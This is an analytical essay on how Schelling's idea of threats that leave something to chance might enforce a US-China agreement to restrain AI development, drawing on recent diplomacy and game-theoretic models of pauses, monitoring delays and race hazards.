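# Threats that leave something to chance as a way to enforce restraint on AI

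## Background: an agreement to hold back on AI and the threat to race again

A restraint agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a deal in which rival powers limit or pause the development of more capable systems. The United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in the technology, have no such agreement. If they made one, each would need a reason to keep it, and the most obvious reason is that cheating would end it. The side that discovered the cheating would resume development at full speed, and so would the cheater. But a return to racing would also endanger the side that imposed it as a penalty, so a government considering cheating may doubt that its rival would go through with it. The economist Thomas Schelling addressed the same doubt about nuclear threats. He argued that a country that cannot believably threaten a disaster can still threaten to create a risk of one,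 through a process that neither side fully controls.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI several times in 2026, but not about limiting it. They agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

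Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. "AI" is the Chinese wording, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026); the White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

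The plans for the November dialogue were modest. The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian talked to people close to the negotiations and listed the likely topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how fast, and how to bring more countries in. The closest the list comes to enforcement is a remark that failure to report should have consequences. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A ChinaTechNews report, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), describes the dialogue as coming "without a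 commitment to slow AI development".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for keeping AI under human control at all times, with no mention of its military uses. Neither account includes a limit on AI development, and Bessent added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

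It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it only as scheduled for that month. Abiri suggested that the two countries move on from incident reports, which help only after something has gone wrong, and discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Even that would be a safety standard, not a pause. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

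*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) mentions two proposals for much stricter limits on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. One is a single international project to develop it, and the other is a global moratorium on developing it. A restraint agreement between states would also need a shared way to measure what it limits, because otherwise nobody could prove that a rival had exceeded the limit.

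### Why both sides would sign, and why either might cheat

Suppose two powers, A and B, have agreed that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Each gains if both comply, for reasons that follow from the argument for racing itself. Katzke and Futerman examine a race between states to build superintelligence. People who want to win such a race assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to undermine even a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and examine its consequences.

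If A's project could strip B of its nuclear deterrent, B has a motive to stop the project while it still can. B might judge that a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, by cyberattack or with conventional weapons, is less dangerous than letting A finish. A could also lose control of the system, and a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could defeat A's own. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, because otherwise other states would keep pace, and theorists think loss of control is most likely when progress is very fast. Competition increases this risk by giving each side a reason to finish before its control measures are ready. Even if A won without a strike or a loss of control, the people running the system would probably hold more power than A's democratic checks could contain.

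The race hazard is the chance that racing itself ends in a catastrophe that harms both sides, such as war or loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate this chance, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that a government that thinks the winner would gain a decisive advantage has no good grounds for thinking the race safe. The argument barely applies to a government that expects AI's military benefits to arrive gradually, which has less to fear from a race but also less to win.

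Both sides are still tempted to cheat. While A holds back, any secret advance gives B a lead, and B may hope to be careful enough to avoid the dangers of a hurried contest. B may also cheat out of fear that A is already cheating. A breach is secret development beyond the agreed limit. For example, B might train a model with ten times the permitted computing power in an undeclared data centre under a military base.

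A will rarely see a breach directly. Instead, it will see an alarm, a monitoring signal that suggests a breach, such as a satellite image of a windowless building with new power lines and a great deal of waste heat. If the building turns out to be a metalworks, the alarm was false. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about monitoring. They argue that a superintelligence project would be too large to hide and easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and that verification has historically worked under such conditions. That is plausible for a national crash programme, but less so for a modest overrun or for better algorithms running on permitted machines, which may not show up in satellite images.

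### No court to enforce the deal

If A does obtain proof and the agreement is a treaty, A can show that B has broken international law, but no higher authority can make B comply. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only with their consent. If the loser ignores a judgment, the winner can turn to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the court's ruling in favour of Nicaragua. In 2016 China rejected an arbitral tribunal's ruling on its claims in the South China Sea.

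International law allows the injured party to suspend or end its own obligations after a serious breach. The United States did this in 2019, when it left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty prohibited. Russia denied the charge and also suspended its participation. If an agreement to hold back on AI were broken, the equivalent remedy would be for A to resume development.

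### Two rankings of the same four outcomes

Whether A would want to use that remedy depends on how it ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, only A races, or only B races. Game theorists have standard names for the common rankings. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is A's ranking and the second is B's, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst.

The prisoners' dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess.

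| Prisoners' dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A prefers to race whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. The first to swerve loses face, but each would rather swerve than crash.

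| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here A still prefers to race if B holds back, but if B races, A does better to stay out (2 against 1). The tables differ only in which outcome is worst. For A, that is B getting ahead unopposed in the prisoners' dilemma and a race between the two in Chicken. A government will see its situation as Chicken if it thinks the race hazard is large enough, and as a prisoners' dilemma otherwise.

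Katzke and Futerman propose another ranking, the trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, including a lead of its own. Each side is then tempted to cheat only if it fears that the other will, so enforcement consists mostly of good monitoring. Their ranking holds only if winning the race is worse than not racing. A government that trusts itself to control whatever it builds will not rank the outcomes this way, and an agreement has to work for such governments too.

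### Racing again as a penalty

Both tables show a single choice, but an agreement runs for years, so A can respond in one month to what B did the month before. This is how the threat to race again could restrain B, which has to weigh a temporary lead against the loss of mutual restraint from then on. A must respond within the response window, the time in which it can still act before B's gain is secure. If B needs eight months to finish its secret model and A notices after six, A has two months to respond.

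Racing again has practical advantages as a penalty. A needs nobody's permission, and the lead that B hoped for shrinks once A races too. A may already have used up some of the milder penalties. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. In November 2026 the best chip that China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and AsiaOne reported that Bessent saw few Chinese orders even for that. A threat to cut off a product that the other side hardly buys would have little effect.

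The difficulty is making the threat credible, which means that its target believes it would be carried out. A thief has reason to believe a shopkeeper who threatens to call the police, since calling them would do the shopkeeper little harm. The thief has less reason to believe a threat to burn down the shop with both of them inside, since carrying it out would kill the shopkeeper too.

In the prisoners' dilemma, A's threat to race again is credible, like the threat to call the police, because B can work out that A would rather race than sit still once B is racing. In Chicken, the threat is closer to the one about the fire. A would rather accept B's lead than run the race hazard, and if B knows this, it can cheat and expect little more than protests. The hazard that makes restraint worthwhile therefore also makes the threat to race again less credible. Researchers use formal models of restraint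 to work out how large the hazard must be before a state prefers to stay out of the race. B has to guess which outcome A prefers, and A has good reason to claim that it would race even if it wouldn't.

The timing of A's threat also matters. Deterrence means threatening to prevent an action. For example, while both sides are complying, A announces that it will resume development if B trains a model above the limit. B can comply by doing nothing, and never has to admit that it considered cheating. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means threatening to make someone act or stop, as when A has found the data centre under the military base and gives B thirty days to shut it down. B then has to give up something it already has, by a deadline and in full view of A, and A has to show that it still means what it said before the breach.

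## Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

The United States had a nuclear version of A's credibility problem in the 1950s. It threatened to answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe with nuclear war, which would have devastated the United States too. Schelling's answer, in chapter 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was to threaten a risk of war instead of war itself.

### Why "may" is usually a weak threat

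The chapter begins with the rule that a government making a threat should normally say that it will act, not that it may. That seems to exclude this solution. Suppose A tells B that it may resume development if B trains a model above the limit. B learns that A can still choose not to resume. B can then ask what A will prefer once the secret model exists, and in Chicken, A will prefer to stay out. If B goes ahead and A does nothing, A has confirmed B's guess, and its next threat will be less credible.

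The usual remedy is for A to give up the choice in advance. The US government did this by stationing troops in Western Europe. They formed a "trip wire", too weak to stop the Soviet army but certain to suffer heavy losses in an invasion. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues that Washington would have had to fight after tens of thousands of American deaths, even if it cared little for Europe.

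Full commitment is dangerous if the threat fails, though. B might cheat anyway because it misjudged A, or because part of its armed forces ran the secret project without its leaders' permission. A would then have to start the race it wanted to avoid or lose its credibility. In such cases, Schelling saw some prudence in threatening a risk instead of a certainty. If a government threatens a one-in-twenty chance of general war and the other side goes ahead, both still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it. But the target faces the same odds, so a risk low enough for the threatener to accept may not deter the target.

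### A decision that nobody fully controls

A "may" threat can work if the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. A then tells B, in effect, that it may or may not race, and that A itself cannot be sure which. Something other than A's preferences has to supply the uncertainty. For nuclear war, Schelling named several possible sources:

- an accident or a mechanical failure
- a false alarm
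- panic, madness or mischief
- a misreading of the other side's intentions, or a correct reading that the other side has misread one's own
- the influence of third parties
- imperfections in the way governments make decisions

Schelling expected even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders to make imperfect decisions. Its response in a crisis can depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished and how forcefully one adviser speaks. An officer with delegated authority may not decide as the president would have. Secrecy also limits how far officials can prepare together. A government therefore cannot predict exactly what it will do.

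Suppose the Soviet Union puts pressure on West Berlin. The United States puts its nuclear forces on alert, and the Soviet Union does the same. Each side now fears that the other may strike first, so officers have less time to check a strange radar signal and more reason to believe it. The chance of war has risen, although neither government wants war. Soviet leaders can foresee this and avoid the extra risk by leaving Berlin alone. The risk could therefore deter them even if they think Washington would never choose nuclear war over the loss of Berlin.

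Nobody has to intend such a threat. The alert is a sensible precaution that also adds risk. Governments have good reason not to advertise the risk, since they would have to admit they are prone to panic and error. Schelling thought it would be understood without being stated.

The threat also remains credible after a crisis that ends peacefully. Schelling compared this to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one turn has no reason to think the game safe. Suppose Soviet leaders think a Berlin crisis is equally likely to carry a 10 per cent risk of war or none. If they provoke a crisis and no war follows, their belief in the 10 per cent risk should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent, because they would probably have escaped in either case. If Washington had instead threatened certain war and then done nothing, it would have shown that it was bluffing. The comparison with roulette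 is limited because a government cannot count the bullets and has to infer the risk from experience. After ten crises without a war, the same leaders' belief in the 10 per cent risk should fall to about 26 per cent.

### Trip wires and the slope

Schelling used this idea to reinterpret the American troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, rather than a single wire that sets off a general war. As the invader advances from wire to wire, the daily probability of a general war increases. This explains how a threat to fight a limited war can deter an invader even when the defender expects to lose that war. Besides the casualties and the cost, the invader has to consider that the fighting may grow into a nuclear war that neither side can stop.

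A series of wires also helps against salami tactics, in which an aggressor takes steps too small to set off the threatened response. Slantchev gives the example of the Soviet Union sending military advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the local forces, then a whole division to keep order, until West Berlin is cut off without a clear invasion at any point. Similarly, B could exceed its computing limit by 5 per cent this year and 10 per cent the next. If A's only threat is an all-out race, B can expect A to let each of these steps pass. A series of wires makes every step risky, because each one adds a little to the chance of a race.

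Schelling similarly describes the "brink of war" as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the drop. The ground is uneven, and neither the climber nor anyone watching can tell exactly how much more dangerous the next step is. A climber who moves down the slope may slip despite every effort not to, and drag down a companion on the same rope. People tend to imagine the brink as the edge of a cliff, where a climber can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. A climber standing there cannot frighten the companion, who knows that the climber does not want to jump.

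Brinkmanship, in Schelling's sense, means deliberately creating a shared risk of disaster that one does not completely control. The risk has to be real, so to raise it a government has to do something that makes everyone less sure that a conflict can be kept limited, such as sending more troops or introducing a new kind of weapon. It cannot raise the risk by announcing that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today.

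A return to racing on AI resembles Schelling's limited war more than his general war. Country A can order the race deliberately, but nobody chooses the catastrophe that might follow, which is the race hazard. A may well be willing to race if it puts the hazard at 2 per cent, but at 40 per cent it needs to threaten a smaller step, such as letting one laboratory exceed the limit. That step might or might not draw both countries into a full race.

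### Why it is not enough to keep the other side guessing

Some strategists recommend keeping an enemy guessing about whether one will respond. Schelling thought this sound only if the uncertainty does not concern one's own motives. In his example, a government wants to protect a neutral country. It can say that it may or may not defend the country, depending on what suits it at the time, but an enemy will probably take this as a bluff. Or it can station so many troops in or near the country that it no longer knows whether it could stay out of a fight. The enemy then has reason to worry even if it knows that the government would prefer peace.

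The same distinction applies to A. Its president could refuse to say how A would respond to a breach, but B would then work out what the president is likely to want, so the silence would add little uncertainty. A's response would be harder to predict if its legislature, armed forces and AI companies would all react to news of a breach in ways that the president can neither predict nor fully restrain. B may then not know whether there will be a race, even if it is certain that the president doesn't want one.

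### Making the other side stop

If A parks its car across a road to deter B from passing, B has to decide whether to crash into it. If B's car is already in the way, A can compel B to move only by threatening a crash that A does not want. A threat to crash later gives B little reason to move. Schelling observed that compellent threats therefore often involve harm that begins now and continues until the other side complies.

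Delay can also favour the target. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American ambassador to the United Nations, Adlai Stevenson, told the Soviets he was prepared to wait for an answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this dramatic but very bad strategy, because the Soviets could have used the time to get their missiles ready. If B is secretly training a model, each week of talks brings B closer to finishing it.

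Nobody can sensibly start a certain disaster to make someone else stop, but they can create a risk of one. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe it. But if the first person rocks the boat hard enough to put it in real danger, the second has a reason to row, because the boat may tip over before the rocking stops.

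The threat must not put the boat in too much danger, because the disaster may come before the other person picks up the oars. A large deterrent threat does no harm while the other side complies, as long as it cannot go off by accident, but a compellent threat exposes both sides to risk as soon as it starts. Schelling gives the example of a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each week of refusal. The cumulative risk is almost 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year. If B needs only eight weeks to finish its model, however, it can hold out at a total risk of less than 8 per cent. When A has so little time to respond, it has to create a higher weekly risk, which it also bears.

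If A can stop rocking the boat whenever it likes, B may wait and hope that A loses its nerve first. Schelling therefore preferred risks that only the other side's compliance could end, and he imagined a device with a roulette wheel that would create such a risk. But even a risk that A can stop improves A's position, because without it B would win by doing nothing.

### A competition in risk-taking

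B can rock the boat too, a point Schelling developed in chapter 3 of *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he described international crises as competitions in risk-taking, in which nerve often counts for more than force. He illustrated this with a modified game of chess. If one player's knight and the other player's queen are both across the centre line, the game ends in a disaster that is worse for both players than an ordinary defeat. Whoever crosses first wins the point, because once White's knight is across, Black will not move the queen over and bring certain disaster.

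Schelling then changed the rule so that when both pieces are across, the referee rolls a die, and disaster follows only if it shows a one. Otherwise play continues, and the referee rolls again after the next move if both pieces are still there. Now Black can bring the queen across, accept a one-in-six chance of disaster and hope that White withdraws before the next roll. If neither withdraws, the chance of disaster reaches 42 per cent after three rolls. Arriving first no longer decides the outcome, which depends largely on how much risk each player will accept and what each expects of the other.

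Countries play this game with ships and aircraft. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (*International Security*, winter 2022/23), Pauly and McDermott recall that Schelling's purest real-life example was "buzzing", in which a fighter pilot flies dangerously close to another aircraft. Neither side wants a collision, but one may happen if neither pilot turns away.

The standard theory predicts that the side that cares more about the dispute will accept more risk and win. In a dispute over an AI agreement, that may not be the side that kept its word. If B believes that its secret model will permanently protect it from its rivals, it may accept more risk to keep the model than A will accept to have it shut down. B may also think racing is less dangerous than A does.

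### If leaders can still stop, is anything left to chance?

A serious objection is that somebody still has to decide to start a war, even after two aircraft collide or a nuclear weapon goes off by accident. A leader at the brink seems to have what lawyers call a "last clear chance" to avoid disaster, and a rational leader would use it. A rival that knows this has no reason to give in. The political scientist Robert Powell made a version of this argument in 1985. He held that Schelling's threat also depends on an irrational act, and that if the act is implausible, the threat leaves nothing to chance.

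Pauly and McDermott agree that leaders keep a choice after an accident, but they deny that this makes the outcome safe. They replace Schelling's slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured, and can climb back up or go further down. The uncertainty lies in what the climber will do next. Leaders in a crisis have to decide quickly and under stress, which makes them rely more on emotion. Anger makes people more willing to take risks, and an attack makes them want revenge. Leaders may also believe a false alarm and act on it, or find that a subordinate has acted without them. McDermott (2026) warns that new weapons, including those that use AI, increase time pressure and the risk of misperception.

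Pauly and McDermott's charge that Schelling leaves human beings out is not quite fair. He lists panic and misunderstanding among the sources of risk, and he wrote about the intellectual and emotional limits of leaders during dangerous manoeuvres. But Pauly and McDermott do correct the common view that an accident leads to war by itself. If the danger lies mainly in what leaders decide after an accident, safer machinery will not remove it. Pauly and McDermott recommend that no leader acting alone be able to order the use of nuclear weapons, and that governments take longer to check such orders.

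The historian Marc Trachtenberg rejects many strategists' view that the outbreak of the First World War is the classic case of events getting out of control. Jacques Hymans recalls his argument in a roundtable on the article, also called *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023). On Trachtenberg's account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, could still act for peace in July 1914, but after weeks of stressful negotiation he gave up and let events take their course. If so, he had the last clear chance to avoid war and did not use it. Other historians dispute this account, but it shows how the outbreak of war can remain uncertain until late in a crisis even when leaders never lose control.

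In the same roundtable, Marika Landau-Wells points out that a threat works only if the target finds it plausible that the threatening state would go over the brink, whatever that state's leaders privately expect of themselves. She adds that the risk of a launch caused purely by faulty equipment exists with or without a threat, so it gives the target no reason to yield. Her second point holds for a constant risk, but Schelling was describing a risk that rises during a crisis and falls when the target backs down.

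The threat also works only if the target believes that the danger will end if it complies. In 1969 President Richard Nixon tried to convince North Vietnam that he was angry and unpredictable enough to use nuclear weapons. According to Pauly and McDermott, the North Vietnamese saw through the act. Even if they had believed it, they might have refused to give in, because a leader who is truly out of control might attack even if they complied. So A has to convince B that it might not hold back if B cheats, but that it will if B complies.

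Pauly and McDermott also note that leaders tend to overestimate their control over events. If B's leaders are confident that they can manage a crisis, A may create a real danger without deterring them. Joshua Rovner, another contributor to the roundtable, suggests that such threats may neither give leverage nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott reply that the net effect is still unclear.

The objection about the last clear chance applies more strongly to some parts of the AI case than to others. An attack on a rival's data centres needs an order, which a leader can refuse to give. But nobody has to choose to lose control of an AI system. A developer could in principle prevent it by stopping before the fatal training run, but may not know which run that is. However, a race cannot produce this danger until someone decides to resume development. If A's leaders fully control that decision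 and think the race too hazardous, B can expect them to stay out, however uncontrollable the race itself would be. Chance can therefore make A's threat credible only if A's leaders also cannot be sure of preventing a race after a breach.

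## When a state would choose to go back to racing

Country A doesn't need to leave anything to chance if its leaders would choose to resume development anyway, because an ordinary threat would then be credible. Two formal models from the autumn of 2026 help show when A would race on purpose. In both, the threat is credible if a race is moderately dangerous. If a race is very dangerous, the agreement fails in one model because the threat is not credible, but survives in the other without any threat.

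### Four outcomes and what they are worth

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause in AI development between a leader (A) and a follower (B). It responds to a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause in 2035 and resume in 2040.

In Gan's game, country A proposes a level of monitoring and country B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, both race. If B accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. If only one advances and the monitors find out in time, the other country chooses whether to race again or wait.

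Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control over the outcome is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race, but a country that advances unanswered takes all of it. A catastrophe destroys everything of value. Its probability is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Before the cost of monitoring, this gives four payoffs:

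- C, for cooperation, when both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T, for a country that advances unanswered: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R, for each country in a two-sided race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S, for a country that waits while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan chose the values of survival and control for illustration, with no evidence to guide them. Only the order of the payoffs matters. T is the highest, followed by C, R and S, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma.

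Suppose the monitors catch B. A has already paid for the monitoring, so it only has to compare R with S. Gan's Proposition 3 gives the general condition for racing again. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of catastrophe when one country and two countries advance, Y the value of survival and Z the value of full control. With control shared equally, A gains by racing if

(1 − p₂) × Z/2 > (cost of development − cost of pausing) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

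The left side is the half of control that A recovers, multiplied by the chance of no catastrophe. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to A's survival. With Gan's numbers, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A gains more than it loses by racing again, so B should believe the threat.

B may still hope to cheat unnoticed. Its payoff from cheating is 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if A responds in time, compared with 2.5 for complying. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying. This use of chance differs from Schelling's because the uncertainty is about whether the monitors will find the breach, and B knows exactly what A will do if they find it.

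### Why the response window shrinks

Gan measures the response window as the time B needs to catch up with A's frozen position, minus the time A needs to restart. B begins six months behind but would take twelve months to catch up. At first, 81 per cent of B's progress comes from ideas that spread from A, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply, because they stop making their AI more capable but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause must make the same progress as one that starts on the first day, but has far more computing power to do it with.

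A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to keep the chance of timely discovery at 32 per cent. The table gives Gan's results for an immediate restart, where each country's payoff from racing without an agreement would be 1.0.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
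| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, and they would rather race. If A needed two months to restart its programme, this point would come after 10.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would come after 31.8 months.

Closely matched rivals have less time. If B had as much computing power as A and were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, no agreement between such rivals could begin. Even a government willing to race again can be unable to deter cheating, because it would learn of the breach too late.

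### A race too dangerous to restart

In Gan's baseline, the risk of catastrophe in a two-sided race is 40 per cent. The second column below shows the results of the same formulas for a risk of 70 per cent, a case Gan does not work out.

| Outcome for one country | Gan's baseline, 40% race risk | Altered example, 70% race risk |
|---|---|---|
| It advances unanswered (T) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
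| It waits while the other advances (S) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Only R changes, to 0.3 × 3 − 0.8 = 0.1. R is now below S, so A would rather wait than race again. In the general condition, the left side has fallen to 0.6 and the right side has risen to 1.1. The game has become Chicken, which happens once the race risk reaches about 53 per cent.

B can now expect a payoff of 3.2 from cheating whether or not the monitors catch it, because A will not respond, so more monitoring does not help. But a race would be a disaster for B too, so even a 23 per cent chance of one would be enough to deter B from cheating, if A had a way to create that risk.

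The agreement is also worth more in the altered example, where each country gains 2.4 by cooperating instead of racing, compared with 1.5 in the baseline.

A risk of 70 per cent is plausible in the scenario behind Gan's model. In a simulation based on the AI Futures Project's assumptions, a race that began at the start of the pause would end in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. Gan finds that at that risk A would not respond to a breach by racing, so no monitoring could deter B. A's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months, because safety research continues during the pause and makes a later race less deadly. By month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive, which leaves about four months in which the agreement could hold.

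Under milder assumptions, a race carries a 28 per cent risk. A's threat is then credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from restraint that the agreement lasts only about three days at the baseline monitoring cost. A deliberate threat therefore works only in a middle range, where a race is dangerous enough to justify an expensive agreement but not so dangerous that A would refuse to race.

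### Fudenberg and Koh's three regions

Very dangerous races look less troubling in the model that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published in September in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Their players are two AI firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed below that maximum. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. While it is ahead, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as the gap between that firm and safety research widens.

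Restraint in this model means pacing, or advancing at the speed of safety research, not stopping completely. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety research moves at half the maximum speed, and a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits by half as much as equal progress by the firm raises them. Compared with both firms pacing, a firm that races alone gains an extra 1.0 in profits per unit of time. If both race, each gains only an extra 0.5, because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits.

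These two numbers divide the possible levels of danger into three regions. They are easiest to understand if the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, is the same at any distance beyond safety. (For a hazard that rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

- With a hazard below 0.5, even a joint race is worth its risk. The firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that no player would gain by abandoning alone.
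- Between 0.5 and 1.0, both firms are better off if both pace, but each would gain by racing alone. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1.0, racing alone is not worth the risk either. Pacing is an equilibrium. A strategy of racing in every situation is not, because a firm in the lead would do better to slow down for a while.

The middle region is another prisoners' dilemma, and a threat to race can enforce restraint there. Under Fudenberg and Koh's rule, both firms pace as long as both have always done so, and they race forever after any departure. The rule works if pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing at every later stage. It allows no forgiveness, but in the basic version of the model each firm sees the other's progress immediately and without error.

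The threat to go back to racing is credible because, once B has pulled ahead, the risk of disaster depends only on B's position. A can then race after B and recover some profit without adding to the risk. If A is ahead, it could make both firms safer by slowing down, but it would lose its lead to a rival that never stops. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once.

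Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress. A new model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. A cheater can race for the whole delay before the rival reacts, and it keeps the lead it builds. In the middle region, pacing can survive only up to a maximum delay, at which racing against a rival that reacts late is exactly as valuable as pacing.

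They give no figures for this delay, but we can calculate it from their formula. With the values used above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the longest detection delay the agreement can tolerate is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, because a more dangerous race makes cheating less attractive. Pacing can survive any delay above the middle region, but below it no delay is short enough.

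In the high-hazard region, firms can also sustain pacing without a threat. If each advances at the speed of safety research whatever the other has done, neither gains by going faster. But they may still fail to coordinate on pacing. When progress is hidden, a joint race from a level start remains an equilibrium at any level of hazard, because a firm that slows down alone gives up profit without reducing the danger its rival creates.

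*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that cannot resume development once they stop, and so cannot threaten to race again. When the risk of disaster is high relative to the profit from further progress, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop in time. If they find out too slowly, neither can count on the other to stop in response, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. Such firms need better information about each other, and a risk of punishment would add little.

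### Whether one racer is as dangerous as two

The two models differ on dangerous races because they assume different causes of the catastrophe. In Gan's game, the risk depends on how many countries are racing. B runs a 20 per cent risk if it advances alone, and the risk rises for both countries if A advances too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond safety research, so a lone racer faces the same danger as two racers at the same frontier.

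Suppose that, in the altered example, a lone advance is also 70 per cent likely to end in catastrophe. T then falls to 0.3 × 5 − 0.8 = 0.7, far below the 2.5 that B gets by complying, so B has no reason to cheat, whatever A would do. With the risk of a two-sided race still at 70 per cent, B has reason to cheat only if the risk of advancing alone is below 34 per cent.

Leaving something to chance is therefore useful only if B would gain from advancing alone and A would lose by racing in response. Both conditions can hold if rivalry itself creates much of the danger. For example, a country has less reason to fear a preventive strike if its rival has decided to stay out of the race. B may also rush its safety work less if it thinks nobody is trying to catch up.

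Loss of control fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption better if it comes mainly from the system's power, because an uncontrollable model is dangerous whoever builds it and however many others are trying. A secret project may also be hasty even without a competitor, since it has to finish before anyone discovers it. Katzke and Futerman attribute both kinds of danger to a race, and nobody has good estimates of how much each contributes. A government that thinks most of the danger lies in the technology should worry less about punishing its rival and more about convincing that rival of the danger.

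### The prize for getting ahead alone

B also needs something to gain, which in Gan's game is strategic control. Control is worth 4, four times as much as survival. If the other values in the altered example stay the same, B is tempted to cheat only if control is worth more than 2. Below that, the extra share of control does not make up for the extra cost and risk.

A's decision also depends on the value of control. If control is worth more than about 7.3, A would race to recover its half even at a 70 per cent risk of catastrophe, so its threat is credible again without any element of chance. In the altered example, chance is therefore useful for prizes between 2 and about 7.3. At Gan's baseline risk of 40 per cent, the range is only 2 to about 2.7. A more dangerous race widens the range because it deters A from racing in response but doesn't change what B gains if A stays out.

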